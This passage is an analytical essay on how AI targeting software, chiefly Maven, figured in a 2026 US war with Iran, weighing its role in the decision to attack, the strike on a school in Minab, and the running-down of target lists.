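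Staff who can process a target in a tenth of the time can either check each target more carefully or process ten times as many. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He thinks that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that reviewers have very little time for each one. The officials' case is strongest where the saved time goes into checking, but they have not published how long reviewers in the Iran war spent on each target.

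### The decision to attack Iran

President Trump ordered the attack that began on 28 February 2026, and the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The accounts of Maven by CSIS, Breaking Defense and the Washington Institute contain no evidence that AI influenced the order. But because they cover targeting, this is only weak evidence that AI had no influence.

AI may have made the attack more appealing before it began. Maven can draft courses of action, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, cites a Washington Post report that software let planners do in real time what once took weeks. A president may find it easier to approve a thousand strikes in a day than a slow campaign that gives the enemy time to respond. In March, administration officials projected a war of several weeks, though they said it might take longer. If they based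 that forecast on the pace of targeting, software helped make the war look short.

Feldstein comes closest to claiming this. In his view, leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and wars such as the one with Iran have surprised them. But he infers this from how the war went and doesn't describe a briefing or forecast that Trump saw before giving the order. Leaders have also expected quick victories in many wars without such software, as in Libya in 2011 and Iraq in 2003.

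The earlier attack on Iran points to other causes. The United States and Israel carried it out in June 2025, seven months before the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy, so American willingness to bomb Iran did not begin with that strategy. The attack doesn't show what would have happened without AI, because Maven already had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. None of these accounts covers how officials prepared the options for the June strikes or whether software played any part.

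CSIS also mentions reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a Palantir system that CSIS does not identify, in the 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Seizing a foreign president is a decision to start using force, so it would matter a great deal for the hypothesis whether the software helped anyone choose the raid or only carry it out. CSIS gives no details of either.

### The school in Minab

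On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. O'Connor gives 156, and other counts exceed 175. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

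The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that the building was inside the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. News organisations have reported some support for each of several explanations for why the United States attacked it.

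| Explanation | Support | What the Pentagon has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The target file was years out of date | Reports that officials used old intelligence, and the wall's date | When anyone last reviewed the file |
| People had too little time or ignored warnings | More than 1,000 targets in a day, and reports of ignored warnings | How long the review lasted and who raised doubts |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Reports that cite American officials | Whether Maven proposed the school, or AI played any part |

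Old intelligence is the best-supported explanation, and that kind of mistake can happen without AI, as it did in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

The explanations can also work together. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that copies existing practice repeats that error faster. In his view, the important thing is whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and armed forces rarely ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm.

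Even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, it can lead to more mistaken strikes by making more strikes possible. Suppose that one file in 1,000 wrongly lists a school or clinic as a military building. A campaign against 1,300 targets would hit about 1.3 such places. If software halved the error rate but made it possible to attack 13,000 targets, the campaign would hit about 6.5, five times as many.

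Some proposals would deal with this by slowing the campaign. The opinion article on the missing "stop rule" proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a pause in similar uses of the software, an independent review and a public explanation. A defence bill before the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences operational planning and target selection. Because planning can start before a war does, the rule might also apply to the decision to go to war, but it would not require a pause after a disaster.

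### When the target list ran short

On 11 March Trump told Axios (2026) that the war would end soon because there was "practically nothing left to target". The same day, Israel's defence minister said the war would continue without a time limit. By then American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, and they hit roughly 7,500 more in the following weeks. Trump may have been exaggerating, or analysts and software may have kept finding targets that officials had not known about when he spoke.

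After a ceasefire, the Pentagon drew up a new target list in case talks failed. According to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026), it included fortified underground sites and scattered mobile missile launchers, most of them much harder to find and destroy than the earlier targets. The survival of mobile launchers is relevant to the fear that AI could make a disarming first strike possible, because the United States had Maven, had spent weeks bombing a much weaker country, and had cut Iranian missile attacks by 90 percent within ten days.

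The ceasefire collapsed in July, and American forces began daily attacks to stop Iran from threatening ships, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s threats to expand Iran strikes come as concerns over transparency escalate* (2026). Two weeks later Admiral Cooper recommended stopping. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that he argued the strikes had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and the designated targets were "mostly exhausted". In the Axios report, this remark concerns the campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow waterway through which Gulf oil leaves by sea, although O'Connor presents it as a remark about targets in Iran generally. The Pentagon still had its list of harder targets for the rest of the country.

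Trump had been leaning towards a return to full-scale war, but when advisers brought him a plan on Friday 24 July for strikes that day, he paused the bombing. Under a garbage can model, the plan that was ready for the meeting had the advantage, so this case counts against the model. A shortage of useful targets helped to hold force back, as it had in Gaza in 2014, but there were other reasons. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, was worried about low stocks of the interceptors that protect American forces from missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions*. Ynet reports that advice from other military and civilian officials also influenced Trump.

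The pause lasted less than a week. Axios' *U.S. launches fresh airstrikes in Iran* (2026) is dated 29 July, and two days later Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026) described a possible campaign against energy and infrastructure, meant to make Iran accept American terms. Both the targets and the purpose were different. Israel had similarly expanded its target list in 2023, when it began to attack power targets in large numbers. Running out of targets restrains a government only while its aim stays the same, and a president can change the aim without software.

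Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Missile and drone attacks fell in the first weeks, which supports his claim for that period. But after six months, PBS reported that Iran could still attack ships in the strait. In late November, Khamenei's son was leading the country, the strait was effectively under blockade, and Iranian forces were still attacking American positions and the few tankers that ventured through.

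Feldstein blames an excessive focus on how many targets American forces struck rather than what the strikes were meant to achieve. The figure of 13,000 targets is accurate enough as a measure of work done, but it measures progress only if each strike brought the United States closer to an agreement with Iran or an open strait, and the later course of the war suggests that many did not. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections on 3 November.
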